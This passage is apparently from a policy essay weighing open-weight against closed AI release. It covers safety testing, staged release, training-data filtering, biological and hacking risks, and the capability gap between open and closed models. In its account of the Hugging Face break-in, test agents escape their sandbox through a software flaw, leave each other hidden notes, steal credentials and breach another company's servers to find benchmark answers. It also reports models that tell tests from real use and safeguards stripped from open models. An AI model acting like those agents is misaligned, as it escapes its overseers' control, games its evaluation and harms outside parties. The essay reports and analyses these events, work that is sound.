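A better version of LeCun's charge is that the same safety-testing rule could stop a company from releasing a model's weights while allowing it to sell access to the model. Testers can leave a closed model's filters and monitoring on, because these will stay on after launch. They have to assume that somebody will remove an open model's safeguards, so they must test it without them. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. That is an exaggeration, but mandatory testing could amount to a ban on open release for the most capable models. Whether that would be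 unfair depends on whether those models are more dangerous when open.

Anthropic would profit from such a rule because it sells access to closed models and loses revenue when customers switch to open ones. It went public the week before LeCun's post, in an offering that Faisal puts at $81 billion. Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and several signatories make their money by hosting them. LeCun chairs a company that contributes open-source tools and competes with the closed laboratories for investors and researchers.

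OpenAI and Google signed the letter only after their absence made news. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that their signing left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three companies depend on. The two signatures are weak evidence of what OpenAI and Google believe about safety. Z.AI's admissions about open weights are more persuasive because they go against its commercial interest.

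### Policies between open and closed

Most recent proposals would let developers release some models fully and restrict others. Özcan and colleagues suggest open access may remain appropriate for most systems. For frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, they propose letting only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment in a closed environment without downloading them. That looks safer than sharing the weights with vetted researchers, given how quickly someone leaked the first LLaMA.

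Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Under their scheme, developers can release green models fully, with basic documentation and safety practices, but should stage or restrict access to yellow models and suspend the release of red ones. They recommend assigning a model to a zone by testing what a capable attacker could get out of it after modifying it. They would also set the danger threshold lower for open models than for closed ones, because a developer loses most of its other protections when it releases a model openly.

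Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then more people gained access, including through an API. The company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders a head start that a simultaneous release can't, but they have to use that time to repair their own systems because attackers eventually get the same model.

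Amodei told the senators in 2023 that it was hard to detect all of a model's bad behaviours without first deploying it broadly. That supports LeCun's case for having many testers, but it also means some faults will appear only after the weights are out. Broad access through a developer's service would expose many of the same faults while the developer could still withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust.

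One cautious developer also can't achieve much alone. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 then scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure these risks, but the two companies were clearly working to different standards. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

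Özcan and colleagues also ask whether some future models will be too capable for any safe form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them. LeCun has accepted that some models should stay closed. If the closed models turn out to be the most important ones, thresholds will produce the concentration of power that he fears more than misuse.

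## Evidence on safety fixes, attackers and defenders

Openness may help people find and repair a model's faults sooner, but it usually slows the delivery of the repair.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model have the same fault, and count each day that one copy runs unrepaired as one copy-day of exposure. If the model is closed, its developer repairs every copy on day 40, and the total stops at 40,000 copy-days. If the model is open, outside testers help to produce a fix by day 15, but the owners of 200 copies never install it. The total is 15,000 on day 15 and then grows by 200 a day, so after *t* days it is 12,000 + 200*t*. The open model's total is lower than the closed model's from day 15 until day 140, when it reaches 40,000 and keeps growing.

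The result depends heavily on how many people never update. If the closed fix comes on day *c*, the open fix comes on day *o*, and a share *s* of the copies never get the open fix, the totals are equal on day *o* + (*c* − *o*)/*s*. If 5% of copies never get the fix instead of 20%, the totals are equal on day 515, by which time many users may have moved to a newer model. If half never get it, they are equal on day 65.

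The example assumes that the open fix comes 25 days sooner, which LeCun would have to show. It also treats all copies alike, which is reasonable for a fault that harms the model's own user, such as bad medical advice. But if the model will help with a fraud or a weapon, a malicious user will refuse the fix, and it hardly matters how quickly everyone else installs it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. Without needing the model's weights, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It couldn't have done the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

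### What outsiders have done with the weights

*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* points out that some safety research does need a model's weights, such as work on the model's internals or on a version that doesn't refuse requests. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, some of the work of AISI's team that studies models' internals also depends on weights.

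In August 2026 engineers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI reported that they had tampered with 21 popular open-weight models, as an attacker might, and found they could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026). This is the kind of outside scrutiny LeCun has in mind. Developers can use the findings when they train their next models, but this won't fix the copies already in use.

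In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a fix for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that avoided answering some political questions. Perplexity retrained the model to answer them and published the new weights as R1 1776. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have done this if the model had been closed. However, users of the original had to switch to the new model to benefit.

Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, in which more than 100 experts review the research. In its February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that a wider pool of testers makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. They add that attackers can study an open model's weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

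### Safeguards that survive a download

A developer that can't deliver fixes after release has a strong reason to build in protection beforehand. Adding it at the end of training hasn't worked well. Researchers have tried "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

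Filtering the training data has done better. It aims to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, so that nobody can unlock it later. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with documents related to biological threats removed. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed documents, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this material, which made filtering roughly ten times as effective as defences added after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

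Filtering has clear limits. O'Brien's filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They also say that filtering works better on whole fields of science than on niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. It may not work for hacking at all, because a model that can't recognise a way into a system isn't much use for defending it.

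This research supports LeCun in one respect, because O'Brien's team published its methods and any developer can apply them to an open or closed model. Casper and colleagues argue that the field needs openness about methods and evaluations, not only weights.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known evidence that open models help defenders comes from an accident at OpenAI, a closed laboratory. In July 2026 the company was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to turn a real vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable internal model. It left off its products' safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

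OpenAI says in its technical report that on 8 July the agents began exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They left notes for one another in Artifactory's folder names. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and they found its users' credentials exposed online. One agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets when they processed it. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

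Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it uses a language model to sort through security alerts. Its staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to closed models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

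The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this let them do in hours what would usually take days, and the attack data and stolen credentials never left the company. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

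Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the lesson LeCun would: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". Forlini (2026), who quotes him in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also points out that his business depends on open models. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) worries that restrictions meant to make people safer are having the opposite effect. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) notes that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American ones that had failed it. Hugging Face itself was more careful, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

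The case shows that some defenders need a model that will examine malicious code and that they can run privately. It doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because it is one incident and the attackers happened to be using closed models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion, but ended it by closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials.

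Registration is another way to get round the refusals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest hacking models to organisations that register. A company that registered before an attack might not be blocked during it, but would still have to send its stolen credentials to an outside provider.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the security firm Graphistry was recommending GLM-5.2 to defenders, while hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get it to help with attacks. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This lack of refusals made the model useful to Hugging Face, but it makes the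 model equally useful to intruders.

The harm from open release is well documented in at least one area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A better model doesn't give victims a comparable means of defence against this material.

### Patching against attack

Defenders have gained most clearly in finding flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks, 14 of them high-severity, and that Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Opus is a closed model, but it was working on open-source code, so this is evidence for LeCun's argument from the precedent of open-source software, not for releasing model weights.

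A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI has made that information much easier to use. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to its restricted model Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them. The model also built eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, so keeping code secret gave only modest protection. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, got similar results in October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. According to its *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's researchers used the model to turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

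Anthropic therefore concludes that anyone who hasn't yet installed a published fix faces a much larger threat than before. A staged release gives defenders only a little of the time they need. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Well-run companies can patch a lot in two weeks, but many small ones won't have started.

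### Biological weapons

The RAND study that LeCun cited to TIME compared people who had a language model with people who didn't, which is the right design for measuring marginal risk. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published in January 2024, Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked teams of three to plan a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts judged whether the plans could work, and their judgments showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

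That was good evidence about the models of 2023. The researchers warned that they hadn't measured how far those models were from being useful, and later results suggest the gap was small. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. Working out why an experiment has failed is a practical skill of the kind LeCun said a language model couldn't supply.

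RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* directly challenges LeCun's argument about practical skill. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argues that language models can describe the elements of such a success in words. Three 2024 models tested for the paper, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate instructions in conversation. However, making an explosive is much easier than growing a virus, and a conversation can't show whether a beginner could follow the instructions in a laboratory.

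Open models aren't far behind closed ones in biology. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The leading models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a version for harm and reported that even this version stayed below the company's own threshold for high capability.

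LeCun's other premise, that models only regurgitate public data, is harder to judge in biology. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made much the same defence of their chatbots in April. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, said some of the chatbots' answers combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an attacker may be unable to choose the right facts and put them in order even if every fact in the plan is public.

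The premise is now wrong for software. OpenAI's agents broke out through a flaw in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about, and no model could have copied the exploit from public data.

### The gap, and what caused the progress

The gap between open and closed models matters to both of LeCun's claims because it shows how fast new abilities spread and how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare before anyone can download a similar model. Estimates of the gap vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those whose questions are private, so developers can't have trained on them.

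| Source | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

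Through most of 2025, AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat by mid-2026. A lag of a few months can still make a large difference. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

None of these figures shows that open release made AI advance faster. A small gap could mean that open developers contribute a great deal, or that they are good at following others. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues say that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open models, and that advances in closed systems inform open research. Some open developers have also trained their models on closed models' outputs. To separate these effects, someone would have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced if laboratories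 had published their papers but kept their model weights private. LeCun's strongest examples, such as the transformer paper and PyTorch, would still exist in that scenario.

The gap also means that two of LeCun's aims conflict. His hopes for diversity depend on open models staying close to the best closed ones, but each month by which they narrow the gap leaves defenders one month less to prepare for hacking.
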